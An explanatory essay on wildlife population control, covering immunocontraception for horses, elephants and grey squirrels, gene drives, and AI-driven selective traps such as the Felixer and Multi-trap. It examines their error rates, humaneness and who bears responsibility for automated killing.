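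On Assateague Island in Maryland, where PZP treatment began in 1988, the horse herd stopped growing after two years but took 11 to shrink markedly. *Effects of Porcine Zona Pellucida Immunocontraception on Mare Body Condition* (Rutberg and Grams, 2024) found that mares without foals at two western sites regained condition faster than mares with them. In South African reserves, elephant births fell significantly after three to five years of PZP. Researchers there have also tried rotating the treatment, so that each cow has longer gaps between calves but still breeds. This seems better for a social animal than making the same cows infertile for life.

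Animals can learn to avoid the treatment. In Romania's Danube Delta, staff first darted feral horses from 25 to 30 metres away, but had to fire later darts from 40 to 60 metres. The pregnancy rate there was 14.6 per cent among treated mares and 81.5 per cent among untreated ones.

### The grey squirrel contraceptive in 2026

Britain has about 2.7 million grey squirrels, far too many to inject. People introduced them from North America in the nineteenth century. They outcompete native red squirrels, carry a virus that kills the reds, and strip the bark from trees. Since 2017 the government's Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA) has been developing a vaccine that greys could eat in a hazelnut paste. Like GonaCon, it would block sex hormones in both sexes.

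Digestion normally destroys such a vaccine, so the team packs it in capsules made from plant spores, which protect it until it reaches the gut lining. The UK Squirrel Accord's *Celebrating progress & world first for fertility control research* reports that rats became infertile after feeding freely on the bait, but reports only "a reaction" in grey squirrels. According to Discover Wildlife's *A hazelnut-flavoured contraceptive for grey squirrels*, the vaccine is about 50 to 60 per cent effective, a figure that seems to come from the rats, and the team wants to reach 70 or 80 per cent.

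That improvement could decide whether the programme works. Suppose half the adult squirrels survive each year and, without contraception, births would add one young per adult. Contraception then has to prevent half the births to keep the population stable. If 80 per cent of the squirrels eat enough bait and the vaccine works in 55 per cent of those, 44 per cent of births are prevented and the population still grows. If the vaccine works in 75 per cent, 60 per cent of births are prevented and the population falls by a tenth each year.

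The team expects to apply for a licence in 2028 and to have a product in 2031 at the earliest, though field trials could start sooner. ShootingUK's *Grey squirrels* (2026) also estimated in October 2026 that a product was five years away. The programme is still in the first of the four stages listed in UK Squirrel Accord's *Fertility Control Research*, and the Accord is still raising money to finish the work, according to Haw's *UKSA honoured with CMA award* (2026).

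Licensing may cause more delay. Webb (2026), in *Royal support for squirrel contraceptive plan*, reports that people in Norwich abandoned a plan to give pigeons contraceptives because of licensing problems. Campaigners say it is often unclear whether such products count as veterinary medicines or as biocides, the category that covers pest poisons.

### Feeders and dose records

Contraceptive bait would be a disaster for red squirrels if they could eat it, so the feeder has to keep them out. Where there are only greys, a door weighing 70 grams keeps out most smaller animals. APHA's *Reducing grey squirrel overpopulation* (2024) reports that in numerous trials with such doors, hundreds of greys got in and the only other animals that did were a few mice. Where reds also live, the door opens only for an animal heavier than 450 grams. Beatham (2025), in *Red squirrel recovery*, says this admits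 more than 90 per cent of adult greys and has so far excluded every red. Two more trials are planned, neither using the contraceptive itself. In one, APHA plans to test the 450-gram feeder on a larger scale, with cameras to confirm that only greys reach the bait. In the other, in Cumbria and Lancashire, volunteers will put dyed bait in feeders with the 70-gram door. The dye shows up in the squirrels' hair, so researchers can work out what share of them ate the bait.

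The 450-gram feeder opens according to an animal's weight, and the cameras beside it only record which species visit. A feeder that opened when a classifier recognised a grey squirrel would be a further step, but relying on a classifier alone would be risky. In Fergus's British test, the newer program mistook every red squirrel for a grey.

Repeated visits make the problem worse. If a classifier mistakes a red for a grey on 2 per cent of visits, and the errors are independent, a red that visits 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting in at least once. A designer could have the door open only when the animal's weight is right and the image match is confident. This would turn away some greys by mistake, but they can come back the next day, whereas a red that gets in may lose a breeding season. Image recognition would be most useful where the target and the protected species weigh about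 the same.

Individual recognition could help with injected vaccines, because a darting team has to know which mares are due. On the Virginia Range, volunteers identify each horse by its colour and markings, using a database with photographs of both sides of the animal. They also get a daily list of mares to find from the database. Schulman and colleagues credit these individual records with much of the programme's success.

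Software that matches photographs, already used for tigers, could suggest the likeliest horses for a volunteer to confirm before firing a dart. This use is still a proposal, and the Nevada results relied on people to identify the horses. If a volunteer darted the wrong mare, one mare would miss her dose and another would get an extra one, which matters given what happened to the Shackleford mares. Animals without distinctive marks would still need ear tags or darts that leave a spot of paint.

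### Scaring animals off and warning people

Some conflicts end if the animal leaves, or if people act before it arrives. The best AI result is at wind turbines, where cameras identify approaching eagles, software predicts their path, and the turbine stops if a collision seems likely. Faunalytics' *Using AI To Reduce Human-Animal Conflicts* reports that this cut eagle deaths by 75 to 89 per cent compared with a site that didn't have it. Eagles can't become habituated to the system, because it doesn't rely on changing their behaviour. More bats than birds die at turbines, but bats are small and much harder for cameras to detect.

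Scaring animals is less reliable. The US Department of Agriculture killed more than a million starlings in one year to protect crops. Researchers have built a prototype that recognises a flock and plays a deterrent sound, but they have not yet shown that it can replace the killing. Starlings get used to noises that never hurt them, and a flock that leaves may land on a neighbour's field.

Other deterrents wear off in the same way. Marco Musiani and colleagues reported in 2003 that lines of hanging flags kept wolves away from cattle on one ranch for about 60 days before the wolves crossed them. That may be long enough for a calving season but not for a whole year. AI could slow habituation by triggering a sound deterrent only when the target species appears and by varying the sound, but each harmless alarm still gives the animal a chance to learn to ignore it.

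A trial should report results by week. If 90 per cent of flocks leave in the first week and 40 per cent in the eighth, an average of about 65 per cent does not show that the device is losing its effect. Systems that warn people, for example by texting villagers when a camera detects an elephant, do not depend on animals continuing to respond, but people also stop responding if too many alarms are false.

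### Vaccination, fences and relocation

Vaccinating badgers is meant to reduce disease without reducing badger numbers. Defra is sending a new field force to vaccinate them in priority areas of England, but its announcement gives no results. The County Down trial doesn't show what vaccination achieves alone, because vets also killed the badgers that tested positive. In models, adding a contraceptive helps because fewer unvaccinated cubs are born. The extra cost should be small, since staff have already trapped the badgers to vaccinate them.

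Fences have allowed Australian conservationists to return small marsupials such as bilbies to places where cats and foxes had wiped them out. But managers first have to remove the predators inside, usually by killing them. A fence can also block migration, and animals that breed well behind it may eventually need contraception.

Relocation is often less kind than it sounds. Mary O'Bryan and Dale McCullough reported in 1985 that only about 15 per cent of the deer moved off Angel Island in California survived a year. Relocated animals may starve, be hit by cars on the way home, carry disease to the new area, or cause the same trouble there. Prithiviraj Fernando and colleagues tracked relocated elephants in Sri Lanka and found that moving them spread the conflict with people and increased elephant deaths. Managers should follow relocated animals for at least a year before counting relocation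 as non-lethal.

### Inherited infertility

A gene drive is a genetic change that an animal passes to more than the usual half of its young. If each carrier has two surviving young, an ordinary gene passes to one of them on average, so a rare gene stays rare. A drive with a 95 per cent chance of passing to each one produces an average of 1.9 new carriers, enough for carriers to multiply about 600-fold in ten generations while they are still uncommon. If the change also makes females infertile when they inherit two copies, the population can eventually collapse.

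Massei describes the technology as still at an early stage. In 2022 Luke Gierus and colleagues used laboratory mice and a computer model to estimate that releasing about 250 altered mice could eliminate an island population of 200,000 in roughly 20 years. This could appeal to people who object to poison, because the last mice would die of ordinary causes.

The ecological objection is that the gene drive might spread beyond the island. Possums are a pest in New Zealand but native and protected in Australia, so one altered possum carried across the Tasman Sea could threaten the species there. Wild populations may also evolve resistance to the drive, which would leave altered animals in the wild without controlling possum numbers.

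Consent is just as difficult. Managers can stop laying poison if the public turns against it, but they may be unable to recall a gene drive that has spread. Islanders who agree to a release can't consent for everyone else whose wildlife it could reach, and Indigenous peoples may consider altering an animal's genetic inheritance wrong whatever the outcome. Research in closed laboratories, and on drives designed to die out after a few generations, is much easier to justify than a release.

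### Choosing a method

Four facts about a population narrow the choice considerably, and it is best to take urgency first because it can rule contraception out.

1. **Urgency.** Estimate how long the threatened species can last, and how long it would take for the animals harming it to decline enough. If the second period is longer, contraception alone will fail.
2. **Access.** Multiply the share of females that a team can treat by the share of births that treatment prevents in them. If the result is below the threshold for stability, the population will keep growing.
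3. **Size.** Injections suit closed populations of tens or hundreds. The Virginia Range shows that thousands are possible with enough volunteers, but hundreds of thousands need a bait. Where new animals keep arriving, the team has to treat them too.
4. **Lifespan.** A long-lived species with few young is easier to hold steady but slow to reduce. If there are already too many, it may be necessary to remove some first.

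In one model of grey squirrels, a short cull followed by contraceptives reduced numbers as fast as continuous culling, at much lower cost. People who oppose all killing would reject the cull, but those who want fewer deaths have a good reason to consider the combination.

The hardest case is protecting an endangered animal from a predator, because an infertile predator still hunts. Suppose 70 per cent of an island's cats survive each year and births would add 60 per cent of the current number. Preventing half the births would hold the number of cats steady. If those cats kill 30 of the island's last 100 birds each year, and 20 young birds join the flock, the flock still loses ten a year. Killing half the cats would cut the losses to about 15, and the flock would grow by five. Without contraception, though, the cats would return to their old number in under three years.

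Rakiura was less suited to fertility control than this example because people could reach so few of the cats. If the rangers had sterilised and released the 122 cats they trapped, all of them would have gone back to hunting pukunui.

Red squirrels in Cumbria may face a similar problem. Robert Benson, who chairs a local red squirrel group, told Discover Wildlife that he fears the county could lose them all within five to ten years, and the contraceptive is at least five years away. The Forestry Commission's *Grey squirrels* (2026) says that targeted management of greys has consistently allowed reds to stabilise and recover in key areas. For now, this management is mainly trapping and shooting. Stopping today in the hope of a contraceptive in 2031 would spare many greys, but Cumbria might have no reds left by then.

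## Using traps that decide when to kill

An ordinary trap goes off when any animal touches its trigger, so trappers often put it in a box or on a platform to keep away animals they don't want to kill. This protects birds and pets, but it can also deter wary stoats. Some newer devices use software to identify animals and kill only certain species, without a person approving each kill. These devices don't need the box, so they can be much more open. How safe they are depends on how often the software is wrong and what the device then does to the wrong animal.

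### How a Felixer kills a cat

Thylation, an Australian company, makes the Felixer, which squirts poison onto feral cats as they walk past. Cats prefer live prey and often ignore poisoned bait, so the device relies on their compulsive grooming instead. *Feral cat management tool*, a guide for Australian land managers, and the reports of field trials describe how the device works, step by step.

1. An animal walks past a solar-powered box beside a track or fence and interrupts several laser range-finders (lidar) at different heights.
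2. Software checks whether the animal's size, shape, speed and direction fit a cat or a fox. Newer units also have a camera, and image-recognition software has to confirm that the animal is a cat.
3. The box fires gel containing 8 milligrams of 1080 at the animal's side, from up to 4 metres away.
4. The cat licks off the gel and dies, usually within hours.
5. The box reloads itself, and two minutes later it can fire again.

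The box photographs every animal that triggers the sensors, whether or not it fires. Older units have a "standard" setting and a "conservative" one. The conservative setting applies extra checks, so it fires at fewer of the other animals but also at fewer cats. Pets can wear Bluetooth tags that switch the box off.

The choice of poison is a second safeguard. Wayne, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23*, estimate that about 1.5 milligrams would kill half of all average-sized cats, so one squirt contains about five times that dose. A woylie, a small marsupial of Western Australia, would have to swallow 19 squirts to run the same risk. But dogs are more sensitive to the poison than cats, and the older sensors sometimes misidentify small dogs as cats.

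### New Zealand's AI traps

The Multi-trap, from the New Zealand company Critter Solutions, strikes the animal instead of poisoning it. Predator Free NZ's *Can AI help catch the last stoat?* explains that software inside the trap combines images with readings from other sensors. The software must identify a target species three separate times, each time with confidence above a user-set threshold, usually about 95 per cent. The trap also checks that the animal is positioned for a humane kill, which a mechanical trigger can't do. It then strikes and resets itself.

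On Waiheke Island, near Auckland, about 1,800 ordinary traps have helped kill most of the stoats, and the surviving stoats avoid the traps. The team there first ran its Multi-traps for several months in a mode that only records. Frank Lepera, who manages the stoat operation, says the Multi-traps never identified a non-target animal, such as a weka (a flightless native bird), as a target, but he doesn't say how many weka came near. People also use the company's traps on feral cats in Australia, where the law protects possums. Helen Blackie, the company's research lead, told RNZ (2025) that the software needs very good data to tell a black possum from a black cat.

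The AT520-AI, from NZ Autotraps, has a lower threshold for certainty. According to Predator Free NZ's *Next-gen traps built for NZ's toughest terrain*, it arms itself when the software is 80 per cent certain that the animal is a target, such as a rat or possum. If the software identifies a kea or weka, the whole trap locks for a set period. Kea are notorious for playing with traps, so a project at Te Kinga, on the West Coast, left unarmed traps out for a year and monitored them with trail cameras, which recorded no interactions. This suggests that kea there mostly ignore the traps, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the software would recognise a kea that approached one.

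In March 2026 the Department of Conservation (DOC) announced its first network of AI traps, on the Heaphy Track, a walking route in the South Island. DOC (2026) planned 35 traps around three huts and 40 around two populations of *Powelliphanta*, critically threatened land snails that rats eat. The traps need checking once a year, whereas the older ones needed a visit every month or every four months. DOC was still installing the network, which it calls a trial, so the announcement describes DOC's hopes for the traps but gives no catch figures. Yearly visits save a lot of labour, but a trap that began to strike badly could injure animals for months unless it reported the fault itself.

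### Where the Felixer worked and where it misfired

Four field trials give a much better idea of how the Felixer performs. *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (Moseby, McGregor and Read) describes a 2018 trial of 20 units in a fenced paddock in arid South Australia. *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps for the control of feral* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of up to nine units in Sturt National Park, in the New South Wales desert, from 2021 to 2023. Wayne and colleagues used up to eight at a time in Western Australia's jarrah forest. *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (Rickards, Read and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of units without poison, mostly in Tasmania. Only the Sturt trial included units with AI cameras. The other results are out of date because they concern sensors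 that newer units no longer rely on alone.

| Trial | AI camera | Cat passes identified as targets | Other passes identified as targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia | No (history) | 33 of 43 (77%) | None of 1,024 |
| Sturt, older units | No (history) | 20–23% on conservative, 40–43% on standard | 11, nine of them kangaroos |
| Sturt, newest units | Yes | 43.9% of 123 | None in 601 nights |
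| Jarrah forest, armed, conservative | No (history) | 31% of 80 | None of 2,110 |
| Jarrah forest, armed, standard | No (history) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 7 of 1,645 (0.43%) |
| Tasmania, unarmed | No (history) | 47% | Tasmanian devils, 23.1% of 528; wombats, 3 of 25; spotted-tailed quolls, 1 of 507; eastern quolls, none of 154 |

In Sturt the devices fired on 292 of 1,144 cat passes, with rates from 20.3 to 43.9 per cent depending on the model and setting. Pedler and colleagues suggest that earlier trials had higher rates because the manufacturer later made the software more cautious. The AI camera performed only slightly better with cats than the standard lidar setting. It had no misfires in 601 nights, while the older units had 11 in 4,723. At the older units' rate, we would expect about 1.4 misfires in 601 nights, with roughly a one-in-four chance of none. The AI units may well be safer, but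 this trial is too small to establish it.

Pedler and colleagues also report that the Felixers classified 99.93 per cent of non-target passes correctly. About two thirds of the detections in Sturt were vehicles, small rodents, or moving plants, debris and the like, most of which are easy to tell from a cat. For red kangaroos the error rate was 0.7 per cent, about ten times the average. The Tasmanian figures are worse because devils are about the size of a cat and move in a similar way. An error rate from one place therefore depends on the local animals as well as the device.

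*The bush turkey among the cats* (Reardon-Smith 2025), an anthropologist's account, describes how people took Felixers from the desert to Kangaroo Island and the rainforests of Queensland, where practitioners began to record misfires. Felixers have fired on koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. The manufacturer added the AI camera in response. Rickards and colleagues asked for tests of that camera on devils in particular.

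John Read, who led the early pen trials of the device, co-wrote three of these four studies and reviewed the fourth. The Tasmanian paper included unflattering results despite his involvement, but trials by people who had no part in developing the Felixer would still be valuable.

### Testing a device before arming it

Because the animals differ so much, each new site needs its own test. The Australian guide says to run a Felixer without poison for at least two weeks, and not to arm it if it wrongly identifies non-target animals as targets in more than 0.5 per cent of their passes. According to Reardon-Smith, people often spend several months on this, training the AI until the errors stop.

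A Felixer's error rate depends heavily on where it is placed. In one jarrah forest test, Wayne and colleagues deliberately put unarmed Felixers near thickets full of tammar wallabies and recorded two errors in 133 passes, or 1.5 per cent. At another site, there were two errors in 1,955 passes, or 0.1 per cent. Both figures exclude errors involving woylies and western grey kangaroos, which the regulator exempts because they tolerate 1080 so well.

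An average error rate can also hide a high rate for one species. Suppose 20 devils and 1,980 birds pass a device that fires on 23 per cent of devils and never on birds. It makes about five errors in 2,000 passes, or 0.23 per cent, which meets the limit. A manager should therefore calculate a separate rate for every species the poison could kill.

Two weeks may not be long enough to establish a device's error rate. A device that is wrong 2 per cent of the time has a 13 per cent chance of making no errors in 100 passes. It takes about 600 passes without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.5 per cent. At a quiet site this could take months, and the results may not hold in a season with more young animals.

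Unarmed tests can also overstate how well a device identifies cats. On the conservative setting, Felixers in the jarrah forest identified 52 per cent of cat passes when unarmed but only 31 per cent when armed. Wayne and colleagues think this is because the same cats kept walking past the unarmed units.

### Why a small error rate can mean many wrong firings

Even a device that meets the limit can fire on many of the wrong animals, because there are usually far more of them than there are cats. Suppose 1,000 non-target animals and 20 cats pass a Felixer. If it fires on 0.5 per cent of the non-target animals and 40 per cent of the cats, the expected numbers are

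wrong firings: 1,000 × 0.005 = 5
right firings: 20 × 0.4 = 8.

So 5 of the 13 firings, or 38 per cent, are at the wrong animal, although the software was right about 99.5 per cent of the non-target animals. This share rises as the programme succeeds and cats become rarer. With only two cat passes for every 1,000 by other animals, the device makes 5 wrong firings for every 0.8 right ones, so 86 per cent of its firings are mistakes. Even with 20 cat passes, limiting mistakes to one firing in 100 would require an error rate of about 1 in 12,000 for non-target animals.

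Something similar happened in the jarrah forest, where armed Felixers on the standard setting fired at five cats, 14 foxes (also targets) and seven native animals. The error rate of 0.43 per cent was within the limit even without the exemptions, but more than a quarter of the firings were mistakes.

Those seven animals, four woylies, two western grey kangaroos and a tammar wallaby, probably survived. Each would have to swallow several doses to be in danger, and the gel hit the woylies only on the tail. If seven small dogs had walked past instead, some would probably have died. The Multi-trap doesn't have the second safeguard of a poison that some species can tolerate, because a blow that kills a possum will kill most animals of that size. It therefore needs a much lower error rate than a Felixer to be equally safe.

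### Three checks of the same animal

Requiring three identifications should make the Multi-trap's mistakes rarer, but how much rarer depends on whether the checks are independent. Suppose that each check has a 5 per cent chance of accepting a protected animal as a target. (A 95 per cent confidence threshold doesn't guarantee this.) If the checks were independent, the chance of three mistakes in a row would be

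0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

But the trap checks the same animal in the same light, through the same lens and with the same software. If a possum's dark fur makes it look like a cat in the first image, it will probably look like one in the next. Suppose that after one mistake, each further check has a 90 per cent chance of repeating it. The chance of three mistakes is then

0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.04, or 1 in 25.

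The 90 per cent figure is invented, but software does repeat itself in this way, as it did with all three pictures of red squirrels in Fergus's test.

Repeated checks help with brief problems, such as a blurred image. A trap needs a different kind of evidence, such as the animal's weight, to catch a mistake that persists across checks. The newer Felixers combine lidar with a camera, which helps somewhat, but both depend partly on the animal's shape.

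The same dependence can protect a cat. If a Felixer had an independent 40 per cent chance of firing each time a cat passed, it would have a 95 per cent chance of firing at least once in six passes. When a small young cat got into a fenced reserve in Sturt, a Felixer photographed it six times without firing and killed it after the seventh pass. Pedler and colleagues suspect that the cat was too small for the height of the sensors. If so, the device was little more likely to fire on each new pass than on the one before, and someone should have adjusted the sensors instead of waiting.

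### Whether selective traps reduce suffering

Selective devices look much safer than broadcast poison for non-target animals. In an earlier trial in the jarrah forest, cats took about 0.1 per cent of the poison baits laid for them, while non-target animals took 67 to 88 per cent. Leg-hold traps there injured 45 per cent of the non-target animals they caught, and 12 per cent died. Wayne and colleagues expect that the Felixers killed no native animals.

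The cat benefits much less, because it still dies of 1080. In Sturt, Felixers fired at nine cats with satellite collars, and six of them died. The four with usable records stopped moving after 1.5 to 7 hours, or 3.4 hours on average. In a trial on Kangaroo Island that Wayne and colleagues describe, one cat took more than 25 hours to die. A device can also frighten a cat without killing it. At least 24 of 190 cats survived a firing during the main Sturt trial, 18 of them because staff had loaded too few cartridges. Felixers fired at one male four times in two years before he died.

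The Multi-trap can also be more humane for its targets. It passed independent tests of humane killing for rats, stoats and possums, according to Scoop's *Ground-breaking Automated Species-specific AI Traps Move Closer To Commercial Production*, so a good strike should spare the animal the hours of illness that 1080 causes. But a more selective device isn't always more humane. DOC's *Predator Free 2050 science and innovation* lists the Spitfire, which recognises a predator and puts poison on its belly for it to lick off. One gel under development for rats and possums contains cholecalciferol, which New Zealand's expert panel graded among the worst possum poisons.

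A more convenient device may also lead people to kill more animals. Blackie says that a Multi-trap has killed several rats and possums within hours, where a trap that doesn't reset would have caught one. At Te Kinga, staff had to fly in by helicopter and walk for five hours to service a trap, but they can leave an AT520-AI alone for six months. On the Heaphy Track, DOC will use its AI traps between drops of 1080. The AI traps there replace older traps rather than the poison, so the comparison with broadcast poison doesn't justify them.

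When managers replace poison with traps, the benefit to the target species depends on how many animals the traps kill. Let *k* be the number of trap deaths that would be as bad as one death by poison. The change is an improvement only if the traps kill fewer than *k* times as many animals as the poison did. Suppose a poison drop kills 300 possums every three years, an average of 100 a year. Someone who thinks a death by poison is ten times as bad as a death in a trap could accept up to 1,000 trap deaths a year, but someone who cares mainly about the life each possum loses would choose a *k* close to 1 and could accept only about 100.

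Cost still limits the use of the Felixer. In the two months for which Pedler and colleagues give figures, the devices in Sturt cost between 274 and 597 Australian dollars for each cat they fired at, close to the 299 to 571 dollars per cat for a professional shooter. Faults also put the devices out of action 15 to 18 per cent of the time. If mass production makes them cheaper and more reliable, managers will be able to afford to kill cats in many more places, including places where killing them does little good.

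The effect on cat numbers has varied widely. Moseby and colleagues estimate that Felixers killed nearly two thirds of the cats in the South Australian paddock in six weeks, but a fence kept new ones out. In Sturt, cat activity in the treated area was less than half that in a neighbouring untreated area, but the trial compared only one area of each kind, and fences partly enclosed the treated one. In the open jarrah forest, Felixers fired at 4 to 17 cats in each of four trials, but cat activity fell significantly relative to an untreated site in only one trial. At another site, cat activity overtook that of the untreated site about six weeks after the team removed the devices.

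Wayne and colleagues conclude that Felixers in such places would have to run for most or all of the year, which means sustained control of the cats. A manager who chooses this should check whether the woylies are increasing, because a Felixer that fires month after month may only be killing new cats as fast as they arrive.

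## Keeping people responsible for automated killing

Nobody approves a Felixer's individual shots. People choose the place and the settings, load the poison and leave. If the device then kills the wrong animal, the ranger who placed it, the agency that bought it and the company that wrote its software can each blame the others. Managers can avoid this by having a person take part in each kill, or by making one person responsible for everything the device does.

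### How much a person decides

*The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots* (van Wynsberghe and Donhauser, 2017) cites an international standard under which robots range from partial autonomy, where people take part, to full autonomy, without active human intervention. For devices that kill wildlife, it helps to divide that range by what people do.

| What a person does | Example | What the person can't do |
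|---|---|---|
| Approves each kill (in the loop) | A trapper who shoots a caged cat | Act on an animal that comes when nobody is available |
| Watches and can stop the device (on the loop) | A robot working under supervision | Stop a shot that is faster than human reactions |
| Sets species, place and threshold beforehand | Felixer, Multi-trap | Correct a mistake about a particular animal |
| Sets only the place, bait and housing | Spring trap | Exclude an animal that fits and takes the bait |

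An ordinary spring trap kills with nobody present, and it kills any animal that can set it off. Someone who accepts spring traps therefore can't object to an AI trap merely because no person decided to kill that particular animal.

If trappers leave the protective box off an AI trap because they trust the software, nothing else protects a bird when the software is wrong.

An AI trap is also harder to predict. In *Robots and Respect*, a philosophical paper on autonomous weapons, Sparrow places landmines at one end of a spectrum of autonomy because pressure alone sets them off. He reserves the word "autonomous" for weapons that choose targets without human oversight and are so complex that, even when they work perfectly, people can't be sure what they will attack and why. A spring trap doesn't meet this definition, but a trap with a trained classifier probably does, because its owner can't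 say beforehand which dark possums it will mistake for cats.

### The starfish robots

The crown-of-thorns starfish eats coral on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. By 2005 Matthew Dunbabin, a roboticist now at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), had software that recognised it about two thirds of the time. Killing one then meant injecting each of its 20 or so arms, so his robot was at first meant only to find starfish for divers, according to ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*. In 2014 researchers found that a single injection of bile salts was enough. Smithsonian magazine's *Sea-Star Murdering Robots Are Deployed in the Great Barrier Reef* explains that the salts damage tissue and provoke an immune response that kills the animal in less than 20 hours.

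QUT then built COTSbot, named after the starfish's initials. QUT's *COTSbot eliminating invasive reef species* describes a robot designed to search for up to eight hours and give more than 200 injections. Its developers planned to increase its independence in stages. The New Daily (2015) reported in August that an operator would at first confirm each starfish before the robot could inject. According to Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*, researchers viewed the robot's camera images over a link to a Wi-Fi-enabled boat and approved each injection. Once the robot had worked well this way, they let it act autonomously and monitored it. Vision Systems Design's *Vision-guided underwater robot to seek and destroy harmful starfish* reports that when the software could not identify an object with confidence, the robot photographed it for a person to identify later,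 and that the answer helped to improve the software.

This is a sensible way to introduce a killing machine, but little evidence about its accuracy has been published. Smithsonian magazine gives COTSbot a recognition rate of 99.4 per cent. QUT's *Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef* (2018) gives the same figure for RangerBot, its smaller and cheaper successor. Neither account describes the test. If the figure means that the robot recognised 99.4 per cent of the starfish it met, it doesn't show how often the robot would inject something else. If it means that 99.4 per cent of the objects the robot identified as starfish were starfish, there would be about one mistake in 200 injections.

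RangerBot hasn't replaced the divers. In 2018 QUT had five working robots but still needed more tests and approvals. That year it adapted the design to spread coral larvae over damaged reefs. QUT's *Restoring our reefs and oceans* set a goal of more than 200 units in use by 2025. But the Great Barrier Reef Foundation's *Crown-of-Thorns Starfish Control Innovation Program Synthesis and Impact Report* (2025) describes manual culling as the only control method available. The program's researchers used robotics and machine learning to locate starfish and their feeding scars for human crews, which is close to what Dunbabin's first robot did. In December 2026, Xinhua's *Scientists attract wild starfish using natural lure on Great Barrier Reef* (2026) still described trained divers injecting starfish one by one.

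Dunn (2024), in *Crown of Thorns Starfish On the Great Barrier Reef*, found no online reference to RangerBot injecting starfish after 2018. Dunn works for a firm with a rival drone, but the report by the Foundation, which helped to create RangerBot, gives much the same account.

The crown-of-thorns starfish being culled is native to the reef. On a healthy reef, it helps keep the ecosystem in balance, the biologist Scott Cummins says in Smithsonian magazine's *These Hungry Starfish Are Spiraling Out of Control in Australia*. Killing every starfish a robot recognises would therefore be the wrong goal. Outbreaks can follow when people overfish the starfish's predators or let nutrients run into the sea. Dunn mentions outbreaks of more than 30 starfish per hectare, about double the density that can do significant damage. A classifier can identify a starfish from a single picture, but someone has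 to survey the reef to know whether there are too many.

Animal welfare matters less here than for cats, because a starfish has no brain and may well feel nothing. If it does suffer, a death that can take most of a day is a serious harm whether or not a person approved it.

### The rangers behind a Felixer

Setting up a Felixer takes a lot of skilled work. In the Queensland rainforest, Reardon-Smith watched a ranger repeatedly drag a shovel over the ground until it was level enough for the lasers. The ranger had added a larger solar panel and battery because little light came through the trees, built an aluminium stand to keep the unit steady in the mud, and put artificial grass under it so that rain wouldn't splash dirt onto the camera and sensors. Practitioners also have to train the AI in each new setting, and one national parks employee complained that "everyone wants the output, but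 no one wants to train the algorithm".

Reardon-Smith concludes that such devices don't take the human out of the loop. The devices do still need human labour, but a ranger who levels the ground for one hasn't approved the death of any particular animal. The fieldwork matters for responsibility because it shows who can know that a device has become unsafe. A ranger working on site can find mud on the lens, which an official who only signed the permit wouldn't see.

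The account doesn't measure how many Felixers get this much care, and a buyer who expects a finished product may take much less care with one. Reardon-Smith reports that practitioners who know a species is close to extinction tend to put their effort into action instead of research, which makes it tempting to cut short the months of testing without poison.

### Whether a person should approve every kill

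The usual argument for human approval is that it leaves a record of who was responsible. Sparrow discusses the worry that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap", in which the machine's choices come between a commander's intention and a death. He admits that the argument is controversial and that some of these weapons are simple enough to count as tools. Wildlife traps seem to be tools in this sense, since nobody would hold the trap responsible. A person who chose the settings can be held responsible for the result as well as one who approved a picture. But this person needs to know which software is running. The manufacturer of the Felixer seems to have changed the device's software between trials, so a ranger could test one version and later be held responsible for what another version does.

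Speed is a good reason not to require approval for some devices. A cat may pass a Felixer in a second or two, so a reviewer would have to be watching at that moment, over a connection that many forests don't have. Speed is less of a problem with starfish. According to official figures that Dunn cites, divers culled 50,227 of them in 16,657 hours in 2023–24, or about three an hour. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each picture, approval would take half a minute of every hour. Even at COTSbot's planned rate of 200 injections in eight hours, one person could keep up with about 14 robots. Sending the pictures to the reviewer from underwater would be harder.

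On land, trappers can catch the animal alive, which gives a person time to decide what to do with it. However, a trapped cat may have to spend a night in a cage, which harms its welfare.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Sparrow notes that flying military drones is extremely boring most of the time, and that fatigue remains a significant cause of accidents. Suppose a device selects eight cats and five other animals as targets, as in the earlier Felixer example. An alert reviewer who approves every cat and stops 90 per cent of the mistakes allows an average of 0.5 wrong firings, or 6 per cent of all firings. A tired reviewer who also approves every cat but stops only 20 per cent of the mistakes allows four, or a third of all firings. A manager can check how alert a reviewer is by mixing in old pictures of protected animals and counting how many the reviewer approves.

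Another argument is that people kill more readily when they don't have to see the animal. That is plausible, but someone who taps "approve" on a phone is hardly closer to the cat than someone who set the threshold last month. Being present doesn't guarantee a good decision either. The shooters at Budj Bim chose each koala themselves, but they could hardly have diagnosed pneumonia from a helicopter.

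Human approval is most worthwhile when a mistake would kill a protected animal, there are few requests to review, and waiting does little harm to the target. It adds much less where nearby animals already have another safeguard, such as the woylies' tolerance of 1080 poison.

### Which arguments about weapons apply to animals

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who favours autonomous weapons, argues that they may one day kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Sparrow replies that this may be the wrong standard. An army can't excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by saying that others kill three, because people may reasonably demand that it kill none. Most conservationists already accept some non-target deaths in wildlife control, so they would count it in a new device's favour that it harms fewer animals than leg-hold traps do. A follower of Regan would reject that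 comparison for a wallaby as firmly as for a civilian, so the argument depends more on whether the victim has rights than on its species.

Sparrow also points out that a weapon may correctly recognise a soldier whom it would be wrong to attack, because the soldier is wounded or has surrendered. Traps raise a similar problem, since a correctly identified cat may be someone's pet or have kittens nearby. Armies can reduce the problem by confining autonomous weapons to areas with few civilians, and managers can similarly confine traps to islands with no pets and no cat-sized native animals.

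The argument from respect depends most on the victim being human. Sparrow takes it from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we intentionally do to a person, even in war, must treat him as someone who could recognise our attitude towards him. This relationship seems to be missing when a robot chooses the target. Sparrow doubts that it is always missing, since an officer who fires a missile seldom knows whom it will kill either. His own argument rests on social meaning. Sending a robot to kill someone is disrespectful because most people understand it that way, just as mutilating a corpse is disrespectful although the dead feel nothing.

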